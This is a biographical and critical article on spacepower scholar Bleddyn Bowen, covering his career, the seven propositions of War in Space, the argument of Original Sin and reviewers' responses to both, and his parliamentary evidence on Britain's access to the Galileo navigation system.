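# Bleddyn Bowen: Spacepower Scholar and Critic of AI in Military Command

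## Training and academic posts, from Aberystwyth to Durham

Bleddyn Bowen is a British scholar of strategy and of the politics of outer space, and Associate Professor of Astropolitics at Durham University. Astropolitics is the study of politics, power and international relations in outer space, for now mostly in the region around the Earth where satellites fly. In *War in Space* (2020), Bowen set out a theory of military power in orbit, and he followed it with a history, *Original Sin* (2022). In 2023, Bowen and Cameron Hunter published an article arguing that artificial intelligence cannot take over military commanders' decisions.

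That article is why a specialist on satellites turns up in debates about AI. Bowen came to satellites through strategic theory, the study of how force and the threat of force serve political ends. Strategic theorists have long asked what a commander does and why it is so hard to do well. None of Bowen's degrees is in computing or engineering, but the argument against an AI general is about war, and its strength depends mainly on whether it describes command correctly.

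### Aberystwyth and the thesis

Bowen's degrees are all from Aberystwyth University in Wales. Durham University lists a bachelor's in International Relations, master's degrees in Strategic Studies and Security Studies, and a PhD awarded in early 2016. Strategic studies is the study of military force, including how governments plan for war, why deterrence holds or fails, and why the better-armed side sometimes loses. Security studies is broader and also covers non-military threats.

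The idea of a doctorate dates from Bowen's first master's. Bowen (2015), in *Spacepower and Space Warfare*, thanks Alastair Finlan, who worked in the same department, for nudging him towards one in the winter of 2010–11. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the public funder of British social science, paid for the work under its "1+3" scheme, which covers one year of master's study and then three of research. This probably explains why sources differ on when the PhD began. WGSSS's *Bleddyn Bowen*, a record from the Welsh graduate school for the social sciences, gives October 2011, while Bowen dates the research project from 2012. The second master's would account for the year between them. Alistair Shepherd and Kristan Stoddart supervised the thesis, which Bowen submitted in December 2015 and later reworked into his first book.

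Its full title is *Spacepower and Space Warfare: The Continuation of Terran Politics by Other Means*. The subtitle adapts the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's most famous line, that war is the continuation of politics by other means. "Terran" is a science fiction term for "of the Earth", so the title implies that any fighting over satellites will grow out of quarrels on the ground. Bowen has kept using the line, including in a summary of the theory that Edinburgh University Press (2022) published.

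Clausewitz held that war has no purpose of its own. A government fights because it thinks fighting will help it get what it wants, perhaps a province or only its own survival. What it wants, and how badly, shapes how much it will commit and when it will stop. In *Clausewitz in orbit* (2015), a post for the defence research blog Defence-in-Depth, Bowen explained how a student of space could use this idea. There, Clausewitz's line is that war continues politics "with the addition of other means", which implies that bargaining and domestic politics carry on after the shooting starts. The idea also lets one compare very different wars, for example by asking why one side gave up after losing little in one war when states in others fought on until they were destroyed.

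Bowen's example was anti-satellite weapons. Several articles at the time had discussed whether such weapons might set off a nuclear war, and had classed particular devices as "stabilising" or "destabilising". Bowen objected that no device is either by itself. Whether an attack on a satellite leads to a nuclear exchange depends on factors the articles had left out: what the two governments are fighting about, what each fears from the other, and whether each could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

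One reader of the post replied that physics governs space and that spacepower was "a conceit that politics can trump physics". The reader was thinking of orbital debris, because fragments from one destroyed satellite can hit others and produce more fragments. The warning is fair, but it doesn't refute the Clausewitzian view, which is consistent with wreckage staying in orbit and doing damage. Bowen had himself published an article on orbital debris the year before. Physics determines much of the damage that attacking a satellite would cause, but a government at war still has to decide whether to accept that damage.

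Clausewitz also supplied the concept of friction, the accidents, errors and uncertainty that make simple things difficult in war. *On War* illustrates it with a traveller who expects an easy ride of two more stages before nightfall. He finds no fresh horses at the next post, or only bad ones, then the country turns hilly and it gets dark, and he is glad to find any bed at all. In an army, orders arrive late, the map is wrong, the troops are tired and frightened, and an enemy is working to make everything worse. Each mishap is small, but there are many of them and nobody can list them beforehand. Clausewitz thought this was roughly the difference between real war and war on paper, so he put great weight on a commander's experience and judgement. Bowen adopted that emphasis. In the same 2015 post, which is about satellites and does not discuss AI, he wrote that "strategic creativity and good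 leadership escape quantitative analysis".

### What satellites do for armed forces

Spacepower is the use of satellites and other space systems, and of force against them, for political and military ends. In July 2020, Bowen described it to the British military website Wavell Room, in *Podcast 'War in Space' with Dr Bleddyn Bowen*, as largely logistics and infrastructure, with satellites serving mostly as unarmed nodes that provide services and data.

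Four of those services matter most to armed forces. The first is navigation. Satellites such as the American GPS satellites broadcast precisely timed signals, and a receiver that picks up signals from four satellites can calculate its position. Patrols and ships use GPS to find their way, bombs use it to steer to a set of coordinates, and communications networks use its signal to synchronize their clocks.

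Communications satellites relay orders and reports to places that cables and ground radio do not reach. Britain's own military system is called Skynet. In written evidence to the House of Lords in April 2025, Osborn, a physicist who directs Durham's space centre, pointed out that Skynet, the only space-based command link Britain does not share, relies on five or six satellites that a determined enemy could target.

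Reconnaissance satellites photograph the ground, image it by radar at night and through cloud, or intercept radio and radar signals. One in low orbit circles the Earth about every ninety minutes. Missile-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a climbing rocket. They give a government some minutes' notice of an attack and, in a nuclear crisis, may be as useful for providing some evidence that no attack is under way.

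A force with all this can spread its units over a wide area, so that the enemy finds fewer big targets, and still act together and hit what it aims at with few shots. Bowen told Wavell Room that if the enemy then takes away the satellites, the scattered units cannot coordinate, miss more often, and may run out of ammunition quickly. His example was Israel, whose small and very modern forces rely largely on American space systems for fast, precise operations.

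The American-led campaign against Iraq in 1991, which some writers called the first space war, made this widely visible. In the thesis Bowen recounts that the head of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs America's spy satellites, credited support from space for the coalition's quick victory and low casualties, a view to be expected from someone in that job. Bowen did not dispute that satellites had become essential to American forces, but he wanted to move discussion away from two fixations of the years that followed: weapons stationed in space and the "Revolution in Military Affairs", the belief that precision weapons and networked sensors had transformed war.

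### Washington and Shrivenham

In early 2014 Bowen took the research to the United States as a visiting scholar at George Washington University's Space Policy Institute in Washington. Peter Hays, a professor there, oversaw his stay and introduced him to people working on space policy in the capital. Bowen also presented the work at the School of Advanced Air and Space Studies in Alabama, where the US Air Force educates officers in strategy, and received long comments from Everett Dolman, a theorist of space strategy. He first presented the seven propositions that make up his theory at an Aberystwyth seminar the same year.

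*Bleddyn Bowen*, an author's note for the news site Space.com, lists a teaching fellowship in the Aberystwyth department, followed by a lectureship in defence studies at King's College London. The King's job was at Shrivenham, where the university's Defence Studies Department works inside the Joint Services Command and Staff College. The college prepares British army, navy and air force officers for command and for the staff work of planning operations. Bowen had already taught officers there during the PhD, and later said that both the teaching and the college library had helped with the thesis.

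Bowen's teaching included doctrine, which Bowen distinguishes from strategic theory. Doctrine is a service's own guidance on what its units are for, who is responsible for what, and how best to use a given piece of equipment. It serves one organisation at one time. Strategic theory, as Bowen described it to readers of Defence-in-Depth, educates the judgement of the person who will have to decide. It does this by supplying good questions to ask about a situation nobody has met before, rather than by giving instructions. Bowen acknowledged that an officer can command well without knowing any spacepower theory, or know it thoroughly and still choose badly. Bowen also wrote that a theory of this sort can be useful but cannot be "correct".

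A historian who had once worked on space support for American ground forces disagreed in the comments. The historian said the space staff there constantly quoted Clausewitz and the American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan after reading two-paragraph summaries online. They believed the classics held the answers but had no idea what the questions were. Bowen replied that the classics help people ask questions and never had answers to anyone's particular problem. The historian responded that armies can test their doctrine in exercises, but exercises in space are almost impossible, so people writing space doctrine have only theory to build on. That makes it dangerous, the historian argued, to keep theory and doctrine apart.

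The historian has a point. If theory is the only material available, people will build doctrine from it whatever its author intended, and errors are hard to detect in a theory judged only by its usefulness. Bowen admitted that success would be hard to declare and left the verdict to academic discussion. His position is realistic about the students, though. Officers at a staff college will face situations that no syllabus covers, and rules of best practice will apply to only some of them.

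### Leicester and the making of a field

Bowen moved to the University of Leicester in January 2018 as a lecturer in international relations. Bowen's teaching there included modules on politics and war in outer space and on astropolitics and space policy, as well as a survey of the Cold War from 1945 to 1989, according to the university's *Dr Bleddyn Bowen*. Bowen was still a lecturer at the time of the July 2020 interview but left Leicester as an associate professor. From 2021 to 2025 Bowen was also an associate of the university's Third Nuclear Age project.

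While at Leicester, Bowen also began to organise other people's work. British scholars of international relations had mostly left space to scientists and engineers, and those who did study its politics were scattered. In October 2022 the British International Studies Association (BISA), the discipline's professional body, formally set up an Astropolitics Working Group. Bowen founded the group, and BISA's *New working group* named him and Sarah Lieberman as its first convenors. Others have since taken over that role. The group is open to any approach to the politics of space, from military and intelligence uses to governance and political theory.

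In BISA's *Astropolitics Working Group Mission Statement*, the group's founders worried about the subject's close ties to industry, armed forces and governments, and wanted more academics able to examine space independently. Bowen has such ties himself, as a former staff-college teacher who sits on the editorial board of the Royal Air Force's *Air and Space Power Review* and has briefed several governments. These ties are hard to avoid in a field where so much of the expertise belongs to the people under study, and they make the need for independence more pressing. Bowen has also served as series editor of Studies in Astropolitics, a Bloomsbury Academic book series that gives the new field somewhere to publish.

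### Durham

Bowen moved to Durham in 2024, according to *Dr Bleddyn Bowen*, a biography from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the London defence think tank where Bowen is an associate fellow. The month is less certain. Between 11 March and 21 April that year, Durham University (2024) advertised for an associate professor in its School of Government and International Affairs. It wanted someone interested in emerging technologies who would spend the first four years mainly helping to build a new space centre. Bowen's post fits that description, but nothing confirms that it was the one advertised. After the American election in November, the university was presenting Bowen as a member of the school. If the advertisement was for Bowen's job, Bowen moved between late April and the end of the year.

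The centre opened in November 2024 as the Durham University Space Research Centre, or SPARC, with £5 million in funding. It draws on physics, computer science, law, business and government, as NOF reported in *Durham University launches £5 million space research centre* (2024). James Osborn directs it. Bowen is a co-director, as is Carly Beckerman, a political scientist who studies how leaders make decisions under risk. A year later the core team had sixteen members in seven departments, according to the centre's *SPARC Year in Review* (2025). Some work on laser links between satellites and the ground, which air turbulence disrupts. Others track satellites by telescope, design robots for use in orbit, or study space law and the repair and reuse of old spacecraft. The centre also runs a five-day course for managers in the space industry.

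Bowen covers military strategy and the politics of space, and one project combines these with physics. Britain, the United States and Australia are building a network of radars, the Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability, to watch geostationary orbit, the high orbit where a satellite stays over one spot on Earth. The British site is to be in Wales. Bowen and Osborn wrote a report on the radar in 2025. The Durham University Space Research Centre notes in its brochure that the radar will not cover lower orbits and that its data will need experts to interpret them. In evidence that cites Bowen's books, Osborn also told the House of Lords that the shortage is not always of hardware or data, and that the Ministry of Defence should recruit and train more analysts of its own. Russian and Chinese satellites have already approached other spacecraft closely without announcement. A radar can record such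 a manoeuvre, but governments have not agreed on any keep-out zones in orbit, and an analyst cannot tell from the track alone whether the operator meant to inspect, threaten or attack.

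## War in Space (2020): a theory of military power in orbit

In 1996 the strategist Colin Gray asked where the theory of spacepower was, and who would be the "Mahan for the final frontier". Alfred Thayer Mahan's histories of naval war, published from 1890, had given officers and politicians a way to think about what a navy is for. Nobody had done the same for satellites, though armed forces had used them since the 1960s.

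In *Astropolitik*, Everett Dolman, who later commented on Bowen's doctoral work, argued that whoever controls low orbit can then dominate the Earth. In *Space Warfare* (2006), John Klein adapted the ideas of the British naval historian and theorist Julian Corbett. Bowen learned from both, but complained that Klein kept switching between a theory anyone could use and a plan for the United States. Bowen wanted a theory for any state, and for people who command no forces but want to hold governments to account.

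The idea took about eight years to reach book form. In June 2015, while finishing the thesis, Bowen drew on naval thinkers to argue in Defence-in-Depth that space is more like a coastline than an open sea. *From the sea... to outer space* (Bowen, 2017) developed the first of the thesis's seven propositions and traced it to Mahan and Corbett. The article, which appeared online that year and in print in 2019, closed by suggesting that the Mahan for the final frontier might be Mahan himself. For the book, Bowen reworded some of the propositions and expanded the application of the theory from about four pages in the thesis to a whole chapter on a war over Taiwan.

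### The seven propositions

In plain words, and with an example for each, the propositions are these:

1. Combatants wage space warfare for the command of space, the ability to use orbit and to deny its use to an opponent. Jamming a communications satellite matters only if it changes who can use such satellites during the war.
2. Spacepower is mostly infrastructure, with its own peculiar geography, and it is tied to the ground. In 1997 an input error lasting six seconds on one GPS satellite's timing service crashed 110 of 800 mobile phone sites in the eastern United States for a few hours.
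3. Command of space does not amount to command of Earth. Blinding an enemy's reconnaissance satellites does not remove its army from a captured city.
4. Command of space works through lines of communication, meaning the paths that satellites follow and the signals that pass between them and the ground. Satellites in polar orbits all cross near the poles, so a country far to the north or south could threaten many of them from one place.
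5. Earth orbit is a cosmic coastline, a crowded zone within reach of the land. A missile on a truck can threaten a satellite passing overhead.
6. People think about space from the ground. A defence ministry worried about a land border may buy tanks before it buys a spare communications satellite, much as navies have struggled for money in France, Russia and India.
7. Satellites are scattered, and they scatter forces on Earth. Ships far apart can use GPS and satellite links to fire at the same target, so they no longer need to sail together.

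### What it means to command space

Bowen adapted the phrase "command of space" from "command of the sea". A fleet commands a stretch of sea, without occupying it, when it can use that stretch and stop the enemy from doing so. Corbett held that naval war is about sea communications, or the routes ships use, rather than about conquering territory. Following Klein's lead, Bowen replaced the naval words in a passage of Corbett's on the subject with space ones, and the passage still made sense.

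Command of space has two parts, and a state can have one without the other. Control means keeping one's own satellites working and benefiting from them, while denial means stopping the enemy from using theirs. North Korea has little in orbit to protect, but it could disable the satellites on which American forces rely by exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude. Two large powers might also make orbit unusable for everyone, in which case both would, in Bowen's terms, have practised denial but neither would have control.

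Mahan and Corbett agreed that command of the sea is always partial. The weaker side can still slip ships out of harbour, and the stronger side needs only what Mahan called "reasonably secure communication". Bowen thought other spacepower theorists misread Mahan when they contrasted him with Corbett as someone who wanted a decisive battle every time. Corbett used Mahan's own arguments to criticise the US Navy for seeking out the Spanish fleet in the war of 1898 while neglecting the vulnerable American landings in Cuba. A commander who shoots down satellites while the army loses the signals it needs would repeat that mistake.

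The first proposition may not rule anything out, because almost any successful attack on a satellite changes somebody's use of orbit. Bowen conceded that the point "may seem obvious or banal". It is more useful as a check on planners than as a discovery. Destroying a satellite uses up a weapon for little gain if the enemy can do without it or rent the same service from a company.

### Why orbit is not the high ground

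Bowen uses the term "astrodeterminism" for the belief that events in space decide events on Earth. John F. Kennedy expressed this belief as a presidential candidate in October 1960, when he said that if the Soviets controlled space they could control the Earth. It is tempting because orbit resembles high ground, from which soldiers can see and shoot downhill.

Bowen first replies that command of space is hard to win. An enemy who expects to lose a decisive battle will avoid it or find ways to make losing matter less. Britain could turn to commercial and allied systems if it lost its handful of Skynet satellites, which look like a single point of failure. Iridium, a commercial satellite phone network, has sixty-six satellites, so it would be much harder to silence.

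Even complete command achieves nothing until somebody exploits it. Bowen takes an example from Mahan, in which the French beat the English fleet at Beachy Head in 1690 but failed to cut England's sea route to Ireland, and their enemies won the more important Battle of the Boyne. This is a poor example because the battles took place a day apart, which left no time to exploit the victory at sea. The American Revolutionary War is a better one. The French navy never destroyed the Royal Navy, but it held the waters between New York and the Chesapeake long enough to help force a British army to surrender. This limited, temporary command was enough because troops ashore were ready to use it. The United States had overwhelming superiority in orbit during its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but that did not make the occupations that followed successful.

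Bowen still describes spacepower as indispensable in modern war, but unable to win one alone.

Bowen and Dolman disagree partly because they are writing about different periods. *On the nature of spacepower* (Dennis, 2020) contrasts Dolman's vision of one dominant power with Bowen's view that orbit is contested and plays a supporting role in politics on Earth. But Dolman was writing about an indefinite future in which states harvest the resources of the solar system. Bowen treats that future as a thought experiment and allows that a society dependent on resources from space might be a "true" space power, as Athens and Britain were true sea powers. If such a society comes to exist, Bowen's third proposition will be much harder to defend.

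### The cosmic coastline

Mahan and Corbett wrote largely about states like Britain, which had to cross water to do almost anything abroad. In such wars the two sides are far apart, and a strong fleet can shut the enemy in and keep the fighting away from home. Many writers applied this model to space, and some treated satellites as battleships, a poor comparison because most satellites are unarmed. Bowen kept the ideas of command and lines of communication but rejected the assumption that the two sides are far apart.

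Bowen turned for a better picture to naval writers from countries with long land borders, including the interwar French admiral Raoul Castex, the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov, and the retired Indian rear admiral Raja Menon. They wanted to know how a navy is useful when the enemy is a neighbor and the army will probably decide the war.

Every state with satellites is in roughly that position. Nobody lives permanently off the Earth, so all space powers are land powers. Space begins about 100 kilometres up, and the satellites that matter to armed forces fly below about 40,000 kilometres. Some states with satellites share a border, as India and Pakistan do. If India cut Pakistan off from every satellite, Pakistan could still fight on land, at sea and in the air, so command of orbit would not let India decide how much of a war to fight.

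The most important consequence is that weapons on Earth have an advantage over satellites. A crew can hide a missile launcher or a jammer, move it after firing and resupply it by road, whereas a satellite follows a predictable path and must burn fuel to change it. Bowen calls the space such a weapon can reach a "cone of vulnerability", which widens with height. China's truck-mounted SC-19 missile creates one above Chinese territory, and American destroyers with the Aegis missile system can create one wherever they sail. Attackers can also send special forces to storm a satellite's ground station, which creates no debris in orbit. Bowen doubts that weapons in orbit would transform war, because they would face the same dangers as the satellites around them.

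Shore batteries have weaknesses too. In 1990 Iraq had radar sites that it might have used to jam satellites. It didn't try, and the coalition destroyed the sites early in its air campaign. A state attacking satellites also needs a way to find and track them, although Bowen thinks a determined small state could build a basic tracking system.

War in Space takes its idea of manoeuvre from Castex, who used the word for shifting effort between a main theatre and a secondary one to gain something in the main one. It has little to do with steering satellites. Orbit is the secondary theatre, a flank of the war on Earth, and a manoeuvre there can be commercial or diplomatic. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, for example, the French company SPOT Image stopped supplying Iraq with satellite pictures. One of the company's directors said that SPOT would have sold to Iraq if the American operator of Landsat had.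 Iraq lost a source of intelligence without anyone firing at a satellite, because its suppliers acted together.

Logistics favours the ground for similar reasons. An old Soviet weapon that had to enter orbit alongside its target could launch against it only twice a day, while a crew with a truck-mounted missile has more choice of time and place. Some advanced military satellites take years to replace, and their supply chains cross continents, so a state will fight largely with what it already has in orbit. Bowen cites Egypt's nineteenth-century wars against the Ottoman Empire to show that supply can matter without a battle. The fleets hardly fought, but armies in the Levant succeeded or stalled depending on which side could supply its troops by sea.

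John Sheldon, another spacepower theorist, had objected to comparing orbit with a coast because no landmasses enclose it and depth and shallowness don't apply there. Bowen answers that an analogy can hold despite these mismatches. It needs to capture how close orbit is to the places where people live and fight. But he cautions that nobody can yet land troops from orbit as navies land them on beaches, and that losing satellites during a battle may hurt an army faster than losing its sea lanes would.

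Height is a bigger problem for the coast analogy, which fits low orbit well but geostationary orbit less so. Geostationary satellites are some 36,000 kilometres up, nearly three times the Earth's diameter, and a missile would struggle to reach them by surprise. Jammers can still interfere with them, but they are a good deal safer than satellites in low orbit. Bowen acknowledges the difference and insists that planners learn the details of each orbit.

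### A war over Taiwan

Bowen's worked example is a war between China and the United States over Taiwan. American forces would operate far from home and rely heavily on satellites. China would try to keep them at a distance with precise long-range missiles, and would also need satellites to locate moving ships. Bowen imagines Chinese fishing boats reporting American ships and aircraft by satellite phone. American forces might respond by attacking the land-based centres that process these reports.

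Each side could therefore gain by attacking the other's satellites, but each also has something to lose. Bowen compares a "Space Pearl Harbor", an all-out strike at the start of a war, with "counterspace-in-being", which means holding such attacks back for a critical moment. The second term recalls the "fleet in being", a naval force kept in reserve that worries the enemy because it might come out to fight.

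The early strike is attractive because it could disrupt American forces before they are ready. But the United States would retaliate, and China would need its own satellites for intelligence, tracking and communications in the first stage of an invasion. According to Whitman Cobb, who teaches strategy to US Air Force officers, Bowen concludes that striking first would make little sense for China. She adds in *Book Reviews* that another reader could apply the same propositions and decide that China should strike. That seems right, because the answer depends on how much each side relies on satellites. In the 2017 article Bowen described China's dependence on them as still developing. As that dependence grows, China risks more by starting a war in space.

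The best time to attack satellites also depends on how spread out the ships are. American commanders would want to disperse their ships to make them harder targets, but scattered ships need satellite links more than a compact fleet does. An attack on the satellites therefore does the most damage once the ships have scattered and are trying to act together. An attacker that has used up its weapons on the first day cannot take advantage of this.

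Phillip Pattee, a retired US Navy commander who otherwise admired the book, found this part the most open to dispute. He argued that forces under threat can also hide, rely on deterrence or defend themselves against incoming missiles, and that they have ways to communicate without satellites. Bowen had partly allowed for this. In a passage quoted in Wavell Room's *Book Review*, he lists attacking the satellites and intercepting the missiles, as well as dispersing, among the options for a force facing an enemy with satellite-guided missiles. Pattee's criticism does count against the headline of the seventh proposition, that spacepower "imposes dispersion on Earth", because spacepower makes it more dangerous for forces to concentrate but commanders still choose how to respond.

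### Reviews and the limits of the theory

Reviewers mostly agreed that the coastline was the book's main contribution. Pattee called it the strongest contribution yet to a theory of spacepower. E-International Relations' *Review* particularly welcomed the book's basis in Clausewitz and considered it accessible to non-experts. But Pattee had to look up acronyms and theorists, and Andy Netherwood, a former Royal Air Force officer who reviewed the book for Wavell Room, warned that some practitioners might find it difficult.

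Pattee also wanted more about theories of airpower. Bowen does draw on the Italian airpower theorist Giulio Douhet to explain command, and rejects the common view of orbit as an extension of airspace. But the book does not examine airpower theory as thoroughly as it examines the naval writers. This gap matters because air forces have run much of the military activity in space.

The Space Review observed that Bowen recommends no particular strategy outside the Taiwan chapter. This was deliberate, and Bowen warns readers early on that anyone looking for a war-winning plan "will be disappointed". But if two planners can use the propositions to reach opposite decisions about a first strike, the outcome of a war would be better evidence of the planners' judgment than of the theory's merit.

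Whitman Cobb noted the book's narrow focus on Earth orbit and the very near future. Bowen had defended that choice in it, arguing that only the region up to about 40,000 kilometres is of direct military use for now and that "all else is futurism at this point". Bowen accepts that space beyond that region, towards the Moon, may come to resemble the high seas.

Theorists still argue about where to draw that line. Air University's *Revised Maritime Spacepower Theory* sorts them into a "brown water" camp, which fears that ambitious deep-space plans will cost too much and neglect support for operations on Earth, and a "blue water" camp, which finds its opponents unimaginative. Bowen is much closer to the brown water camp, and kept the coastline at the centre of the next book, as Air University Press noted. The thesis had left more room for the blue water view. In its sixth proposition, Bowen wrote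 that spacepower exists within an Earth-centred mindset "and may outgrow it", but cut those last four words from the version in the book.

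## Original Sin (2022) and public commentary on space policy

*War in Space* examines how states might fight over satellites, and Bowen's second book, *Original Sin*, explains why the satellites are there. Hurst published the second book in Britain in 2022, and Oxford University Press followed in 2023. Bowen (2023) argues that governments developed space technology to make themselves better at killing, and that the Moon landings and the Space Shuttle were "mere sideshows" that distracted the public.

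Original Sin argues that rockets and satellites came out of programmes for nuclear war and espionage, and that today's systems remain tied to those purposes. The title fits both claims, since in Christian theology original sin means both the first human sin and the bondage to sin that followed. In an extract adapted for the magazine ROOM, Bowen notes that the Shuttle's designers had to meet the needs of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and describes the Hubble Space Telescope as an adapted KH-11 spy satellite that looks outwards. The extract also traces the International Space Station to hard political bargaining, including a deal on missile exports that ended an earlier Soviet agreement to sell rocket engines to India.

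Hubble is poor evidence that space technology is still bound to the military. Its design may owe a lot to spying, but the telescope observes distant galaxies. GPS is much better evidence, since the American armed forces still run it and depend on it.

### The book's three parts

The opening part begins with Nazi Germany's V-2 rocket, which slave labourers built and engineers on both sides of the Cold War later studied and improved. Their governments wanted missiles that could carry nuclear warheads between continents. Such missiles could also put satellites into orbit, as the Soviet R-7 did with Sputnik in 1957. The United States also built the Corona spy satellites to photograph Soviet bases. Governments came to interpret the "peaceful" use of space as non-aggressive use, which left them free to spy from orbit.

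Bowen then contrasts Britain with France to show how military choices shaped the rest of their space programmes. Britain, as Bowen later summarised in *The UK in the Global Space Age*, had its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, and its own launcher, Black Arrow, which put the satellite Prospero into orbit from Australia in 1971. It cancelled both because the United States was supplying it with submarine-launched missiles, satellite intelligence and satellite launches, which removed the case for British rockets. The United States offered other Western European countries less in the 1960s and was willing to launch only their "scientific" satellites. France kept building rockets and became the centre of Europe's launch industry.

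India is a harder case for the thesis. Its space programme began with development in mind, and its most explicit military satellite projects came after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Bowen can point to the overlap between Indian rockets and missiles, but this shows only that the technology had military uses, not that it had military origins.

The middle part covers the systems that armed forces and economies now use every day: spy and missile-warning satellites, communications, navigation, and the sensors that track objects in orbit. Much of it is about dependence. During the Falklands War the United States was reluctant to share all the satellite intelligence Britain wanted, and Margaret Thatcher afterwards explored building a British eavesdropping satellite, Zircon. Europe built Galileo, its own version of GPS, partly to reduce its dependence on the United States.

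The last part covers the period from the 1991 war against Iraq to the present. Russia and China built up systems comparable to the American ones. Weaker opponents adapted by hiding, scattering or using difficult terrain, as Serbian forces did in the 1990s. Bowen surveys anti-satellite weapons, from jammers and malicious code to missiles, and warns that some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. A missile-warning satellite can help in a conventional war, but an attack on it may look like preparation for a nuclear one. The book closes with the idea of the cosmic coastline from *War in Space*.

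Bowen still sees grounds for "cautious optimism", provided people recognise the original sin instead of hiding it. Bowen reasons that particular people and governments built these systems for particular ends, so others can make different choices. The ROOM extract rejects a doomed future that only a god could redeem, and says reformers must start from a realistic account of who wanted what. The evidence for optimism has been mixed. Durham University lists Bowen among the expert panellists at a United Nations working group on space threats in 2022. The following year, the effort to agree a report on threats and responsible behaviour failed, largely because Russia refused.

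### What the reviewers thought

Reviewers liked the research in *Original Sin* but disagreed with its title. Jeffrey Caton, a retired US Air Force colonel, praised the context the book provides and its willingness to "challenge trite slogans attached to spacepower". Major Jeremy Grunert, reviewing it in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, recommended it warmly but called its main theme an oversimplification. He pointed out that President Eisenhower's administration proposed limits on military uses of space, with inspections, both before and after Sputnik, and dropped them only when the Soviets refused. He also asked why anyone should single out space, since computing and optics have military histories too and the same reasoning would apply to every tool.

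The Eisenhower example is less damaging to Bowen's thesis than it looks, because the same administration was building the Corona spy satellites, and a government that counts spying as peaceful can propose peaceful uses of space without giving up much. The comparison with computing is a better objection, because Bowen accepts that technologies with both civil and military uses are as common on Earth as in space. Space technology then differs only in degree, in that few governments can build these systems and armed forces are still among their main customers. That difference is worth knowing, but the term "original sin" overstates it.

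Phillip Pattee, who had also reviewed *War in Space*, objected in a separate review for Strategic Studies Quarterly that Chinese armies were firing rockets in the thirteenth century. This hardly affects the argument, which is about the rockets that led to orbit. His criticism that there is too little evidence that the public was unaware of the military side is stronger, since Sputnik alarmed Americans partly because they understood that the rocket could carry a bomb. Pattee also doubted that the book would reach general readers, since it has no human-interest story, and expected most historians and international relations scholars to keep to their own specialties.

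The Space Review's reviewer thought people in the space business would find many of the arguments in *Original Sin* familiar, though more detailed than usual. The reviewer most liked Bowen's attack on the idea of the "high ground", which Bowen calls "vacuous", and noted Bowen's impatience with people who seem more upset about destroying expensive machines in orbit than about killing people on Earth.

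### The high ground and Dark Skies

Bowen had made that criticism before the book came out, in a December 2021 lecture at the Royal Air Force's annual air and space power conference. The lecture came shortly after news of a Chinese test of a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit. According to the University of Leicester's *Spacepower on Earth's 'cosmic coastline' key to future large-scale conflicts, expert warns*, Bowen told the conference that such tests distract from the communications and logistics that satellites provide, and that future space warfare might consist largely of jamming signals and corrupting data. Bowen advised the audience to forget *Moonraker*, the James Bond film with a battle in orbit, and think of *Tomorrow Never Dies*, in which the villain tampers with GPS. Russia invaded Ukraine within three months, and both jamming and cyber-attacks on satellite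 services have been part of the war.

In *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling the solar system would endanger humanity. Whoever controls the air and water in a sealed habitat can control everyone inside it, so settlements would tend towards dictatorship. The technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Deudney therefore wants people to give up on space settlement, but not on scientific probes or satellites that serve the Earth.

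Bowen reviewed the book for the news site SpaceWatch.Global and thought space enthusiasts badly needed to read it. Bowen found the danger of tyranny "all too plausible" and asked whether billionaires would treat settlers as they treat their lowest-paid workers. But Bowen thought Deudney was too pessimistic about extinction, which humanity can bring about with or without settlements. Bowen also rejected Deudney's classification of intercontinental missiles as space weapons, since an arrow flies through the air and nobody calls it an air weapon. Deudney relies on that classification to argue that space technology has so far done more harm than good. Bowen replied that satellites also help governments verify arms agreements and detect launches.

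Bowen's view of Deudney's accounting is in some tension with *Original Sin*, where he says the biggest stain on the Space Age is that it helped make nuclear Armageddon possible. The two positions are just about compatible, since missiles and launchers can share a history without every missile counting as a space weapon. But a reader who accepts the book's account of that history will probably find Deudney's accounting less strange than Bowen does.

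### Galileo and Britain's own satellites

On 9 May 2018 Bowen gave evidence to the House of Commons committee on leaving the European Union. Britain had helped build Galileo, but was about to lose its automatic right to Galileo's secure signal, which resists jamming and is meant for armed forces and emergency services. British firms were also losing access to sensitive contracts. Ministers were talking about building a separate British system.

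In a UK Parliament transcript, Colin Paynter of Airbus put the cost of a British satellite navigation system nearer the lower end of a £3 billion to £5 billion range, and said it would take perhaps four or five years. Bowen agreed that Britain could build one, but expected it to run over budget, as the latest GPS satellites had. Britain would also need someone else's rockets to launch it. Since British forces would probably keep the secure GPS signal anyway, Bowen thought the money would be better spent filling other gaps. Brussels was applying rules that Britain had helped write. Bowen's "hunch" was that the EU had good strategic reasons to keep Britain in Galileo, and that the two sides could reach an agreement.

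Patrick Norris, of the technology company CGI, raised a problem with this. Norway and the United States were asking to use the secure signal with equipment bought from the EU. As Norris understood it, the Ministry of Defence wanted more, including control over the design of its receivers, so Norway's example did not show that Britain could get what it wanted.

Seven weeks later, The Register's *Galileo, here we go again* (2018) described a British system as increasingly likely. Britain never built one, and in 2020 the government put $500 million into rescuing OneWeb, which had a large constellation of communications satellites. RUSI's *Policy in a Vacuum* links the hope of using such satellites for navigation to the Galileo dispute. By 2025 Bowen considered a full navigation constellation beyond Britain's means and suggested looking at ground-based backups such as radio beacons. His hunch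 about Brussels has proved less accurate. The same chapter reports that countries outside the EU cannot take part in the security side of its space programmes, and leaves British access to Galileo to a future settlement.

The testimony reflected a wider complaint about British strategy. In *British strategy and outer space*, Bowen (2018) argued that Britain needed satellites for every military role it wanted to play, and that its strategic thinking had missed this. The article also discussed whether Britain should buy its own Earth observation satellites. Bowen wrote that "Spacepower's time has come" in *A Familiar Frontier*, published in the Royal Air Force's journal.

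The British government set up UK Space Command in 2021, published its first defence space strategy in 2022 and launched Tyche, the first optical imaging satellite owned by the Ministry of Defence, in August 2024. In the 2025 chapter, Bowen withdrew much of his 2018 complaint, writing that spacepower was no longer "as much of a 'missing link'" in official thinking. But he warned against mistaking the small group of test satellites that includes Tyche for a working constellation.

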